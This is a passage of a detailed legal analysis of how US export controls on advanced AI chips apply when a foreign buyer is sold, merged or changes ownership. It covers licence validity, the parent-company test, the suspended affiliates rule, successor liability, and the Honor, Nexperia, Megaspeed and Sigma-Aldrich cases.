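In practice, the manufacturer stops shipping when the sale closes under both of the stricter readings. Their effects differ if the sale falls through or the old owner buys the company back, because a suspended licence could then be used again, while the exporter would have to replace a lapsed one. An exporter that relies on the permissive reading saves perhaps a few months, but if BIS disagrees, it will have exported controlled chips without a valid licence. Few companies would take that risk over a word like "should", particularly when they can ask for an advisory opinion first.

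The exporter also has to find out about the sale. Section 750.7 makes the licensee responsible for passing licence conditions on to the buyer, but it doesn't require the buyer to tell the licensee about a new shareholder. (The State Department's rules on defence trade do require registered companies to report such changes.) BIS can require the buyer to report them through a licence condition, and an exporter can do so in its sales contract. Some applications also rely on a support document, such as a statement from the buyer. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the applicant must promptly tell BIS if it learns that facts in such a document have changed. If the document says who owns the buyer, the applicant would have to tell BIS on learning that the buyer has been sold.

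### Sales planned before the licence was issued

The consequences are more severe if the parties were already planning the sale when the exporter applied, because under section 750.7(a)(2) a false statement or a concealed material fact automatically makes a licence void from the start. The provision on changes of ownership specifies no automatic consequence.

The timing of the sale matters. Suppose the manufacturer applies on 1 March for a licence to supply a foreign data-centre company, and BIS issues the licence on 1 July. If the data-centre company's shareholders signed a sale agreement in January, and the manufacturer knew but left it out of the application, the licence's validity depends on whether the sale was material. The EAR provision gives no test for materiality, but BIS could reasonably call the sale material if the purchaser's identity might have led it to refuse the licence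 or set different conditions. Early talks with several possible purchasers would be harder to call material, since companies often discuss sales that never happen.

It is also possible that the buyer hid the January agreement from the manufacturer. The provision covers false statements in any document submitted in connection with the application, including one the buyer wrote. If the buyer signed a false statement about its ownership, the licence could be void even though the manufacturer acted in good faith. The manufacturer's honesty might reduce any penalty, but it wouldn't make the licence valid.

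A sale agreed in April, while the application is pending, is less clear. The application was true when the manufacturer filed it, but if the manufacturer then learns of the agreement and lets BIS decide without knowing about it, BIS could argue that the manufacturer concealed it. Sending BIS a letter of explanation would be safer. The letter would also help to define what the licence covers, because if BIS knows about the purchaser and still issues the licence, the manufacturer has a good argument that the approval covers the company under its new owner.

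If the shareholders did not consider a sale until September, there was nothing to conceal. The licence was valid when BIS issued it, and only the provision on changes of ownership applies.

### Revocation without notice

BIS can stop deliveries however the word "should" is read. Section 750.8(a) allows it to revise, suspend or revoke all or part of any export or reexport licence without warning. BIS can also stop a transaction at any stage. If chips are already at sea, it can order their return or have them unloaded at any port of call.

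Until March 2011, this power had a condition. Section 750.8 provided for revocation whenever it was known that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. BIS removed those words in a rule under the general title Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations*, and described the change as a clarification of its authority. It can now revoke a licence because it objects to the buyer's new owner, even if nobody has broken a rule.

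The Commerce Department used the power in May 2024, when it revoked, with immediate effect, licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. No sale or merger had prompted the revocations. Republicans in Congress had objected to the chip sales a few weeks earlier, after Huawei launched a laptop with a new Intel processor designed for AI. Since revocation can follow political pressure over a laptop, exporters can hardly expect a licence to be secure after a takeover that worries officials.

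However, BIS can revoke a licence only if it knows about the takeover and acts. Until BIS acts, the status of a licence that has neither expired nor become void depends on section 750.7. The choice among the three readings therefore has practical consequences for an exporter that learns of a sale before BIS does.

### The 6,000 undelivered chips

Take a data-centre company in Saudi Arabia. An American manufacturer has a licence to send it 10,000 chips, and the Saudi company is the only ultimate consignee and end user on the licence. It has received 4,000 chips when its owners decide to sell. The other 6,000, at $30,000 each, are worth $180 million. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, so the manufacturer needs a licence whether the company's owners are Saudi or American. (In Malaysia, by contrast, an American purchaser could remove the need for one.)

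**Share purchase.** An American group buys all the shares. The Saudi company keeps its name, its building and its contract with the manufacturer. Ownership doesn't change until the purchase closes, so the manufacturer can keep shipping under the licence until then. If it can deliver all 6,000 chips before the closing, undelivered chips are no longer a problem, provided that BIS doesn't intervene and the manufacturer didn't conceal the sale when it applied for the licence.

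Whether the manufacturer can deliver the remaining 6,000 chips after closing depends on which of the three readings is right. If the licence continues, it can. On the better reading, it should hold the chips back and apply for a new licence that covers them and identifies the American parent. It can't use the name-change procedure, even if the American group wants to rebrand the data centre, because the company has a new owner. Extending the old licence won't help either, because BIS doesn't approve changes to the parties through an extension.

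The manufacturer could also ask to transfer the licence to the American group under section 750.10, if the group were to become the exporter. But this would not solve the problem with the company receiving the chips, because the Saudi company would still have a different owner from the one it had when BIS issued the licence.

The American group may find that it has little control over the timing. The manufacturer is the licensee, so it has to make the request, although it isn't a party to the sale and may not hear about it until the announcement. A purchaser that is paying for a data centre with 10,000 chips would want the manufacturer's cooperation before it signs, and might make BIS's approval a condition of closing. Otherwise it could end up owning a data centre with 4,000 chips and a contract for 6,000 more that the manufacturer doesn't feel able to deliver. (If the purchaser were Chinese,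 the new application would face the presumption of denial in the Federal Register text of the January 2026 rule.)

**Merger.** The data-centre company merges into the American group's existing Saudi subsidiary. If the subsidiary is the surviving company, the company named on the licence no longer exists. The manufacturer then cannot ship under any of the three readings, because even the most permissive one requires the named company to survive. It needs a new licence in the subsidiary's name.

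The export licence belongs to the manufacturer and authorises deliveries to the data-centre company, which no longer exists. The subsidiary therefore did not inherit the licence, even if Saudi company law gave it everything the data-centre company had. It could well have inherited the contract to buy the 6,000 chips, though. Unless that contract makes delivery conditional on a licence, the subsidiary could be bound to pay for chips that the manufacturer is not allowed to send.

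The 2009 notice doesn't apply, because the licensee still exists. The manufacturer can file its new application before or after the merger, though filing early would shorten the interruption. If the data-centre company instead survives the merger as a subsidiary, the position is almost the same as after a share purchase. The manufacturer can make the same argument that the licence continues, but BIS expressly included mergers among the changes that call for a new application.

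**Asset sale.** The Saudi company sells its data centre, the 4,000 installed chips and its order for the other 6,000 to a separate company owned by the American group. The seller still exists, has the same shareholders and is named on the licence. The manufacturer could ship the 6,000 chips to the seller if the seller had another data centre in Saudi Arabia and would use them there for the approved purpose. A new address in the same country wouldn't by itself require a new licence, though a licence condition might limit the chips to a particular site.

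However, the manufacturer can't ship the chips to the seller if it knows that the seller will hand them over to the purchaser, because BIS has not approved the purchaser as an end user. It also can't rush the deliveries through before closing, as it might in a share purchase, if the chips are meant for the purchaser from the start. To supply the purchaser, it needs a new licence that names the purchaser as end user.

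The one exception is when the original licence already lists the purchasing company, by name and location, as an approved end user. The manufacturer can then send the chips to it directly, provided the licence conditions permit this and include no duties that only the original consignee could fulfil, such as a report that it alone must make. This is unlikely to help with an unexpected purchaser. It is more useful inside a corporate group that expects to move its data centres between subsidiaries, because the manufacturer can name all of those subsidiaries when it first applies.

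## How a new owner changes whether a licence is needed

A takeover can also create a licence requirement for a chip buyer that never needed a licence, or remove the requirement for one that did. The table shows how the rules of December 2026 apply to a company that uses its chips itself, stays in the same country and isn't on the Entity List. "Chinese owner" means an ultimate parent headquartered in China, and likewise for the other nationalities.

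| Company's location | Old owner | New owner | Effect on shipments of the strongest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | German | Chinese | They now need a licence |
| Germany | Chinese | German | They no longer need a licence |
| Malaysia | Malaysian | American | They no longer need a licence, if the exporter meets reporting duties |
| Malaysia | American | Japanese | They now need a licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi | American | They still need a licence |
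| Saudi Arabia | Saudi | Chinese | They still need a licence, and BIS presumes it will refuse one |

Suppliers need a licence to ship to the German company as soon as a Chinese group buys it. They did not need one before the sale, so the company has no existing approval to lose.

### The parent-company test

Under section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR, an exporter needs a licence if the company receiving the chips or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the receiving company itself is located. Morrison Foerster note that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a Chinese group can't avoid the requirement by making a Hong Kong company its ultimate parent.

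Either condition is enough to require a licence. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing group meets the second. A company headquartered in Shanghai meets the first, even if a Japanese group owns it. A Japanese takeover therefore wouldn't remove the requirement unless the company also moved its headquarters.

Companies in the middle of the ownership chain don't affect whether a licence is needed. A Chinese group may own a Malaysian data-centre company through holding companies in the Netherlands and Singapore, and the exporter still needs a licence. If an American group owns the Malaysian company through a subsidiary in Shanghai, the ultimate parent is still American.

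### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS first put this test in section 744.23, as a control on particular end users. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips to section 742.6 and made it part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, exporters had to work out how much of section 742.6 still applied.

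Some apparently concluded that the parent-company test did not apply. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese-owned subsidiaries in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan obtained chips from American suppliers or regional distributors. On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. It alleged that the administration's decisions had given Chinese companies unrestricted access to the most advanced chips.

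The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its guidance two days later, confirming that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Its decision not to enforce the worldwide requirement applied only to chips for companies without a parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS officially says there was never a gap. However, Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials spent the following week arguing about whether their policy had accidentally created one. Tech Times says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, which can't be right if it began with the May 2025 announcement, little more than a year before the guidance.

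BIS has the better legal argument. Announcing that a rule won't be enforced doesn't repeal it, and BIS had limited its announcement to the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. But the critics were also describing what companies did, and BIS's denial is less persuasive on that point. A law-firm article on Mondaq describes "industry-wide confusion" that could have led to inadvertent violations. BIS also directed exporters to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, so it probably expected that some had shipped without a licence they needed.

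The guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Anyone buying a Singapore data-centre company from a Chinese group today would still want to know whether the company's suppliers had licences in 2025 and early 2026.

### Which company is the ultimate parent

The test is easy to apply when one shareholder has a majority at every level of the chain and runs the group from one city. BIS didn't explain in its May guidance how to identify the headquarters or ultimate parent of a more complicated group, and it gave no ownership percentage.

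A headquarters is ordinarily the place from which senior managers run the business. BIS is very unlikely to have meant the place of registration, because several of the largest Chinese technology groups have a top company registered in the Cayman Islands and would all pass under that test. But if the location of management decides the matter, a group could change its status without a sale by moving its board and senior managers from Beijing to Singapore. Changing only its official address would be much less convincing.

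Split ownership makes it harder to identify the parent company. Suppose a Chinese group and a German group each own half of a data-centre company in Frankfurt. There are two companies at the top of the chain, and neither can control the business alone. Or suppose the Chinese group owns 40 per cent and thousands of small investors own the rest. The group may still be able to choose most of the directors. An exporter that looks only for a majority shareholder would then miss a Chinese parent that it would find by looking for control.

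If a Chinese citizen owns a Singapore company directly, the company has no parent. The test, read literally, then depends only on where the company itself is headquartered, whatever its owner's nationality. If the owner is an investment fund registered in the Caymans and managed from Hong Kong, one could argue that the fund is headquartered in either place.

The Mondaq article advises exporters to identify a customer's parent company and headquarters before shipment. The ownership checks that BIS has expected since November 2026 are broader than the test for whether a licence is needed. Finding a 10 per cent Chinese stake in the Frankfurt company wouldn't by itself mean that the exporter needed a licence, but the exporter would need a good reason to decide that it didn't. If in doubt, the exporter can apply anyway, because BIS returns applications for shipments that don't need a licence.

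### The affiliates rule

The Entity List works differently because it names companies one by one. Until September 2025, its restrictions covered a listed company and its branches in the same country but not its subsidiaries, unless BIS listed them too. BIS called this the "legally distinct" standard. A listed company could respond by setting up a new subsidiary, and BIS then had to find it and publish another rule to list it.

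BIS replaced this standard with the Affiliates rule, published in the Federal Register (2025) as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. It did the same for companies on BIS's list of military end users and for some under Treasury sanctions.

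BIS modelled the calculation on the Treasury's practice in sanctions cases. In the table, A and B are companies on the Entity List, H is an unlisted holding company, and the target is a foreign data-centre company. The unnamed shareholders aren't subject to any restrictions.

| Holdings | Calculation | Is the target restricted? |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 35% of the target and B owns 15% | 35 + 15 = 50 | Yes |
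| A owns 34% of the target and B owns 15% | 34 + 15 = 49 | No |
| A owns 35% of H, B owns 15% of H, and H owns 50% of the target | H reaches 50, so its whole 50% stake counts | Yes |
| A owns 49% of H, and H owns all of the target | H stays below 50, so its stake counts as 0 | No |
| A owns 60% of H, H owns 30% of the target, and B owns 20% of the target | 30 + 20 = 50 | Yes |

The first and third rows follow BIS's example, and the others apply the same method. Each company in the chain is either restricted or not, and a restricted company's stake counts in full, so the percentages aren't multiplied together. Multiplying them would give the listed companies 25 per cent of the target in the third row and 49 per cent in the fourth, yet only the third target is restricted.

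If the owners' entries have different terms, the strictest terms apply. Suppose BIS requires a licence for everything sent to B's affiliates but considers applications case by case, while applications for A face a presumption of denial. Applications for the target in the first row would then face a presumption of denial, even if A held the 15 per cent stake and B the 35 per cent stake.

A small share sale can therefore change a great deal. If A sells one percentage point of the target in the first row to an unlisted investor, the total falls to 49 per cent and the restrictions end. BIS foresaw this to some extent. It treats a large minority stake, or directors in common with a listed company, as a red flag that calls for further investigation. The guidelines reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 744* also warn that BIS may later list such companies by name. (This isn't the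 list of approved UAE buyers, which is supplement no. 8 to part 740.)

If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of its customer but not how much, it has to find out, obtain a licence or qualify for a licence exception before it ships. The exporter is also strictly liable, so an honest mistake about a shareholding is no defence. An affiliate that considers the restrictions unjustified can ask the End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that maintains the Entity List, to exclude it from its owner's entry.

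The affiliates rule and the parent-company test can lead to different results for the same company. The test applies only to AI chips and related equipment, and only if the company's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The affiliates rule can apply to listed owners anywhere, and it covers the items in their entries, often every item subject to the EAR. It also depends on ownership, not control, so a listed company that owns exactly half of the shares triggers the rule even if its partner runs the business.

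### Suspended until 10 January 2027

The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce, and the older standard returned. Just before the year ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

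BIS gave no reason for choosing two months. But on the day the extension took effect, China said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American entities for two more months too, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. China linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks. The matching periods suggest that the affiliates rule has become part of those negotiations.

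As of December 2026, a listed company's ownership of a separate subsidiary does not by itself restrict exports to that subsidiary. Unless BIS acts again, the 50 per cent rule will return in January and apply to existing shareholdings as well as new ones. A company that a listed group bought in 2024 could then become restricted without any change in its ownership. Parties negotiating a purchase now therefore have to consider who will own the company after 10 January as well as on the closing date.

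### Honor and Huawei

Honor was a smartphone business within Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020, tighter American rules cut Huawei off from most advanced chips, and in November it sold all of Honor's business assets to a new company in Shenzhen. More than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers backed the purchaser, along with a company owned by the city government. Reuters put the price at about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in running the business.

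Honor soon regained its suppliers, and by mid-2021 it was selling phones with Qualcomm processors, which Huawei could not freely buy. BIS hadn't listed the new company, and Huawei no longer owned any of it, so Honor would have been outside the restrictions even under the 50 per cent rule.

In August 2021 a group of House Republicans asked the Commerce Department to add Honor to the Entity List, arguing that Huawei's sale of the company was a way around the controls. The Washington Post reported the following month that the Defense and Energy departments favoured listing Honor, while Commerce and State opposed it. The committee that decides on listings adds companies by majority vote, so the two-two split left Honor off the list.

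Honor's sale shows that a business can escape a restriction by leaving its listed owner, even when that is clearly the purpose, as long as the separation is complete and officials don't list the business separately. The sale is a less useful example for AI chips because Honor is still headquartered in Shenzhen, so an exporter would need a licence to send it the strongest chips whoever owned it.

### Nexperia and Wingtech

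Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of simple semiconductors for cars and appliances, became subject to restrictions without a sale. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, had taken control of it in 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, partly over Chinese purchases of sensitive chip manufacturers abroad. The listing did not restrict Nexperia at first, because Nexperia was a legally distinct company.

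The affiliates rule changed the licence requirements when it took effect on 29 September 2025. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so Nexperia clearly met the rule's ownership threshold. A temporary licence allowed certain transactions with such affiliates to continue until late November.

The Dutch government intervened the next day. Citing serious failings in the company's management, it used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to give itself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and temporarily put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a custodian's management. Dutch ministers denied acting under American pressure, but according to court documents, US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to obtain an exemption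 from the list.

The Dutch measures probably would not have freed Nexperia from the American restrictions without such an exemption, because BIS had based its rule on ownership, and Wingtech lost control of the company but kept its economic interest. A government can remove an owner from management without changing the company's ownership in a way that BIS would recognise.

China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The United States suspended the affiliates rule in November 2025, which ended its restrictions on Nexperia, and the Dutch government suspended its order nine days later. The dispute over control continued, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and left its own measures in place.

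Nexperia's position under American law therefore changed twice in six weeks, even though Wingtech's economic interest in it stayed the same. The same could happen to a company that buys chips if its owner is listed, and an exporter that checked the ownership only when it signed the contract would miss the change.

### Megaspeed

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, had separated from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023 and then bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia products. Nvidia said at the time that Megaspeed's owners were all outside China and that it had found no evidence of diversion.

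The legality of those sales depended heavily on whether Megaspeed had really separated from its Chinese parent. If it was an independent company run from Singapore, its suppliers could reasonably believe that they didn't need a licence, because BIS wasn't enforcing the worldwide requirement and had not yet singled out Singapore. If its ultimate parent was still Chinese, its suppliers had needed a licence since 17 November 2023. To tell which was true, an outsider would have had to examine share registers and perhaps private agreements.

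American officials have investigated Megaspeed since 2024 over whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments announced that Justice was leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore is conducting its own inquiry (Liang, 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*).

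On 23 November, before either investigation had finished, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips to unauthorised users. BIS did not state that any diversion had occurred. Exporters now need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

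The entries for Megaspeed's Singapore and Thai companies list "7Road International" as an alias. Exporters can see from this that the companies may have used that name before the separation, but it isn't a finding that 7Road still owns them.

BIS can list a company without proving who owns it. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk, and ownership may be only part of the evidence. A listing is also easier for exporters, who can look for a name instead of tracing shareholders. With the affiliates rule suspended, however, BIS had to name all seven companies. A new, legally separate subsidiary would not be on the list, but an exporter would still need a licence if it knew the subsidiary was buying for Megaspeed.

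A company listed by name also stays listed after a sale. If an American group bought one of the seven companies, that company would remain on the list until the committee voted to remove it. Removal requires a unanimous vote, while adding a company takes only a majority. Honor had no entry of its own, so its restrictions could end when it separated from Huawei, whereas a buyer of Megaspeed would take on its restrictions.

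### A Chinese purchaser for the Saudi company

The sale of the Saudi data-centre company to the American buyer did not change the licence requirement. Suppose instead that a Shenzhen group buys all the shares after the first 4,000 chips have arrived. The manufacturer already needed a licence because Saudi Arabia is in country group D:4. It now also needs one because the company has a Chinese parent, and that requirement would apply even if the data centre moved to Germany.

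In practice, a change of ownership matters because it affects how BIS reviews the new application that should follow. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, BIS adopted a policy in 2023 of presuming approval for most buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries, but denial for those with a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China when it relaxed its policy for China in January 2026. The manufacturer is therefore unlikely to get a new licence for the other 6,000 chips while the Shenzhen group owns the company.

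A smaller purchase could have a different result. The last column of the table assumes that the Shenzhen group is on the Entity List and that the affiliates rule is back in effect.

| Shenzhen group's stake | Does the Saudi company have a Chinese ultimate parent? | If the group is listed and the affiliates rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | Restricted |
| 60% | Almost certainly | Restricted |
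| 50%, with a Saudi partner holding the rest | Unclear | Restricted |
| 40%, with the right to appoint most directors | Unclear | Not restricted, but a red flag |
| 30%, with a Saudi majority owner | Probably not | Not restricted, but a red flag |

If the group is listed and the affiliates rule applies, the Saudi company's suppliers could need a licence for ordinary network equipment, spare parts and software as well as the undelivered chips, depending on the terms of the group's entry. Two listed groups owning 25 per cent each would have the same effect as one owning 50 per cent.

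The Shenzhen group might find it easier to get the use of 6,000 chips in Saudi Arabia by renting computing power from the Saudi company than by taking the company over, even if it would run the same models either way. If it rents, the ultimate parent remains Saudi. Above the threshold of 12 million units, the manufacturer still needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers such applications case by case.

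## Chips already delivered when their owner is sold

The Saudi data-centre company already has 4,000 chips, worth $120 million at $30,000 each, when its owners sell it. American export controls still apply to the chips after delivery, but the sale affects them only if it leads to an event that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover.

### How the rules follow a chip abroad

Section 734.3 of the EAR, in BIS's *Part 734*, makes all US-origin items subject to the regulations "wherever located". The EAR also cover certain foreign-made products of American technology, because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. A chip stays subject to the rules no matter how often it changes hands.

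No one needs a licence for a delivered chip unless someone reexports it to another country or makes a transfer (in-country) by changing its end use or end user. Even then, the need for a licence depends on the recipient, the place and the use, much as it does for a new export. If a German company sells its servers to another German company with a German parent, that is a transfer, but normally neither company needs a licence.

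The definition of a transfer comes from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). The older wording, which still appears in University of Washington's *Transfer*, required an item to go "from one person to another person", so it didn't clearly cover a company that kept its servers and used them for something else. Four commenters complained that exporters could not know about or control such changes. BIS replied that it approves the end use described in the application and might have refused a different one. It added that the foreign company may have to obtain the new approval itself.

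The standard first condition of BIS licences also bars the buyer from reexporting or transferring the goods unless the licence, another approval or a licence exception allows it, or unless the new destination, end user and end use would not require a licence.

### Whether a share purchase is a transfer

When an American group buys the Saudi company's shares, the company remains the same legal person and keeps the chips in the same building. The definition of a transfer mentions the end user and the end use but not the end user's owner, so completing a share purchase is not a transfer under the definition as worded.

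BIS's treatment of corporate groups supports this reading. A group with several subsidiaries in one country may need approval to move controlled items between them, even though they share an owner. If BIS identifies end users by legal entity when the owner stays the same, it should also do so when the owner changes.

For certain spacecraft, BIS counts a transfer of "registration, control, or ownership" to a foreign person as an export or reexport. It has no such rule for chips, which gives limited support to the argument that it left them out deliberately. BIS may have written the spacecraft rule only because satellites in orbit aren't in any country, so the ordinary definitions wouldn't cover their sale.

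The export of the 4,000 chips in Saudi Arabia is complete, and nothing in the definitions makes continued possession a new transaction. The best argument against this reading comes from section 750.7, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a change in a listed company's ownership a material change to the licence. BIS used the same word, "material", in 2016 to explain why a new end use needs approval, and it could argue that a buyer under new ownership is no longer the end user it assessed. However, section 750.7 calls for a new licence application after a material change, which fits chips the exporter has yet to ship better than chips already delivered.

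The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published little that would settle the matter. Its *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* covers the 2016 definitions, the standard licence condition and advanced computing, among other topics, but not mergers or changes of ownership. Its 2009 notice on mergers deals with the exporter's licence and doesn't mention delivered goods. The nearest analogy is BIS's answer that an embassy needs no licence for items that remain in its "ownership and control", but that licensing rules apply if it resells them locally. This fits the distinction between keeping goods and passing them on, but it doesn't address the sale of the owner, because an embassy has no shares to sell.

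### What can change after the closing

A new owner usually makes changes to a data centre, and those changes can be a transfer even if the share purchase was not. The table assumes that BIS approved the chips for a cloud service for local banks and that, unless it states otherwise, the chips stay in Saudi Arabia.

| What happens after the share purchase | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The company keeps serving the banks | Neither a reexport nor a transfer |
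| The new parent appoints different directors and managers | Not a transfer in itself |
| The company stops serving the banks and trains AI models for the parent | Transfer, because the end use has changed |
| The parent's own staff take over the machines and run them for the parent | Probably a transfer, because the parent has become the end user |
| The company leases the servers to a sister company | Transfer, because the end user has changed |
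| The company sends the servers to a data centre in Bahrain | Reexport |
| The company sends the servers to the United States | Neither, because BIS doesn't treat a return as a reexport |

The difficult cases fall between the second and fourth rows. A parent can set prices, choose customers and approve budgets without using the chips itself. But if its engineers decide each day which jobs the machines run, and all the jobs are the parent's, the Saudi company is only nominally the end user. BIS has not set a test for when a parent's involvement reaches that point.

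Much also depends on how the manufacturer described the end use in its licence application. "Commercial cloud services" would cover many new customers, but "cloud services for Saudi banks" would not. The new owner therefore needs to read both the application and the licence, although they belong to the manufacturer.

If the new parent's staff are foreign persons, revealing controlled technology to them can count as an export or reexport even if no equipment moves. But BIS explained in 2016 that seeing equipment doesn't necessarily reveal the technology in it. An engineer from the new parent can probably walk through the data hall without causing a violation, but giving that engineer controlled design files could cause one.

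### When another company buys the chips

An asset sale is simpler. If the Saudi company sells its 4,000 chips to a separate company that will use them, the end user changes, so the sale is a transfer even if the servers stay in their racks and the same technicians maintain them. In Saudi Arabia, the transfer needs a new licence unless the original one already lists the purchaser as an approved end user and its conditions allow the transfer.

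A bank might buy the chips and lease them back to the Saudi company, which would go on running them for the same customers. The owner would change but the end user would not, so on the wording of section 734.16 there would be no transfer. A lease to a new operator would be a transfer, because it changes the end user even though the owner stays the same. A purchaser that can't wait for a licence could in principle take title to the chips at closing and let the seller keep operating them until BIS grants it. But the seller would have to remain the real user, and a licence condition might forbid the arrangement.

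### Licence conditions and earlier violations

After a share purchase, the Saudi company remains bound by any licence conditions that BIS directed at it. The American parent isn't a party to the licence, but it now controls a company that must file the reports, keep out prohibited users and protect the site. An asset purchaser has accepted no such duties, but BIS can impose them in the licence that approves the transfer. Licensing the transfer also gives BIS a chance to review the new user, which it doesn't get in a share purchase.

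An export violation can also restrict what a later owner may do with the chips. Section 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, known as General Prohibition Ten, forbids people to deal in an item if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The ban covers buying, selling, storing and using the item, and BIS says it also covers servicing. If the purchaser's lawyers discover before closing that 500 of the chips reached Saudi Arabia without a licence, the purchaser needs BIS's permission to buy and run them, even though it had no part in the original shipment. Deliberately avoiding the question wouldn't protect the purchaser, because the EAR's definition of knowledge includes wilful avoidance of facts.

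This may explain why BIS, in its May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned buyers, let data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". A company would have little need for that assurance if its supplier had obtained every necessary licence.

### Sigma-Aldrich and successor liability

The purchaser may also be liable for the seller's export violations. In the leading case, the Sigma-Aldrich group of St. Louis bought the business of Research Biochemicals, a partnership that exported toxins such as tetrodotoxin, in 1997. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, charged Sigma-Aldrich Corporation with 366 violations, all from before the purchase: 264 unlicensed exports, 39 false statements on export documents and 63 failures to keep records. It also brought cases against two Sigma-Aldrich subsidiaries.

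Sigma-Aldrich Corporation and one subsidiary bought all the partnership's units, which are roughly equivalent to shares, for about $18 million. The partnership then transferred its whole business to the other subsidiary, Sigma Aldrich Research Biochemicals, which agreed to take on its contracts and liabilities. That subsidiary continued exporting toxins without licences for another year.

The Sigma-Aldrich companies argued that the export rules didn't provide for successor liability. ACC Docket's *A Lean Approach to Evaluating and Addressing Export Compliance Issues* explains that a company that buys assets normally doesn't inherit the seller's liabilities unless one of four exceptions applies. The exceptions typically cover a buyer that agreed to assume the liabilities, a deal that was in substance a merger, a buyer that is merely a continuation of the seller, and fraud. In August 2002,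 administrative law judge Peter Fitzpatrick rejected the companies' argument and refused to end the case without a hearing.

Fitzpatrick relied partly on a federal rule of interpretation under which the word "company" can include a company's successors. He also applied a test of "substantial continuity". Shapiro (2004), in *Mergers, Acquisitions And Due Diligence In International Trade*, lists its five parts. The judge considered whether the successor:

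- kept the same employees, supervisors and premises;
- made the same products;
- used the same business name;
- kept the same assets and general operations;
- presented itself to the public as a continuation of the old business.

The subsidiary that took over the business appeared to pass the test. Fitzpatrick was more cautious about the two companies that had bought the partnership units. He wrote that an owner of units ordinarily isn't liable for the partnership's wrongdoing unless it controlled the operations. But he had seen no evidence that the subsidiary had paid anything for the business, so the other two companies might have acquired the assets first and then passed them down to it. He left that question for the hearing.

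BIS announced a settlement on 4 November 2002, the day the hearing was due to begin, with a fine of $1.76 million for 318 charges. According to the settlement papers in the Bureau of Export Administration file, only 80 of the charges concerned exports by the old partnership. The other 238 concerned the acquiring subsidiary's own conduct, so the group would have faced a serious case even without successor liability. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

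The Commerce Department nevertheless presented the case as a precedent. Kenneth Juster, the under secretary in charge of BIS, announced that corporations would answer for export violations "committed by companies that they acquire". Sigma-Aldrich's lawyer, Stanley Marcuss, disputed BIS's account of the ruling, according to the trade newsletter Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. His objection was reasonable, since Fitzpatrick had only refused to end the case early. Morgan Lewis notes that Sigma-Aldrich never challenged the ruling in the US courts. A court could still reject the ruling, but few buyers would want to pay for the lawsuit.

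Soon afterwards, Boeing paid $32 million to settle charges over transactions that Hughes Space and Communications made before Boeing bought it. That was a State Department case under separate rules on defence trade. Lawyers still use Sigma-Aldrich as their standard example for BIS's rules.

Liability for past violations can survive either a share sale or an asset sale. A company whose shares are sold remains liable for its own violations, and BIS can pursue it without relying on successor liability. An asset purchaser that keeps the Saudi data centre's staff, building, machines and customers would satisfy most of Fitzpatrick's test. The purchaser's best protection is to find the violations before closing, since Commerce criticised Sigma-Aldrich for failing to discover the earlier exports and for letting them continue.

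### When licence conditions end

Section 750.7(i) releases exporters and foreign consignees from certain licence conditions when the goods become eligible for a licence exception or no longer need a licence. If the goods qualify only under an exception, that exception's terms replace the old conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't excuse earlier violations and still treats the goods as subject to the EAR, so a later reexport or transfer has to follow the rules in force at the time.

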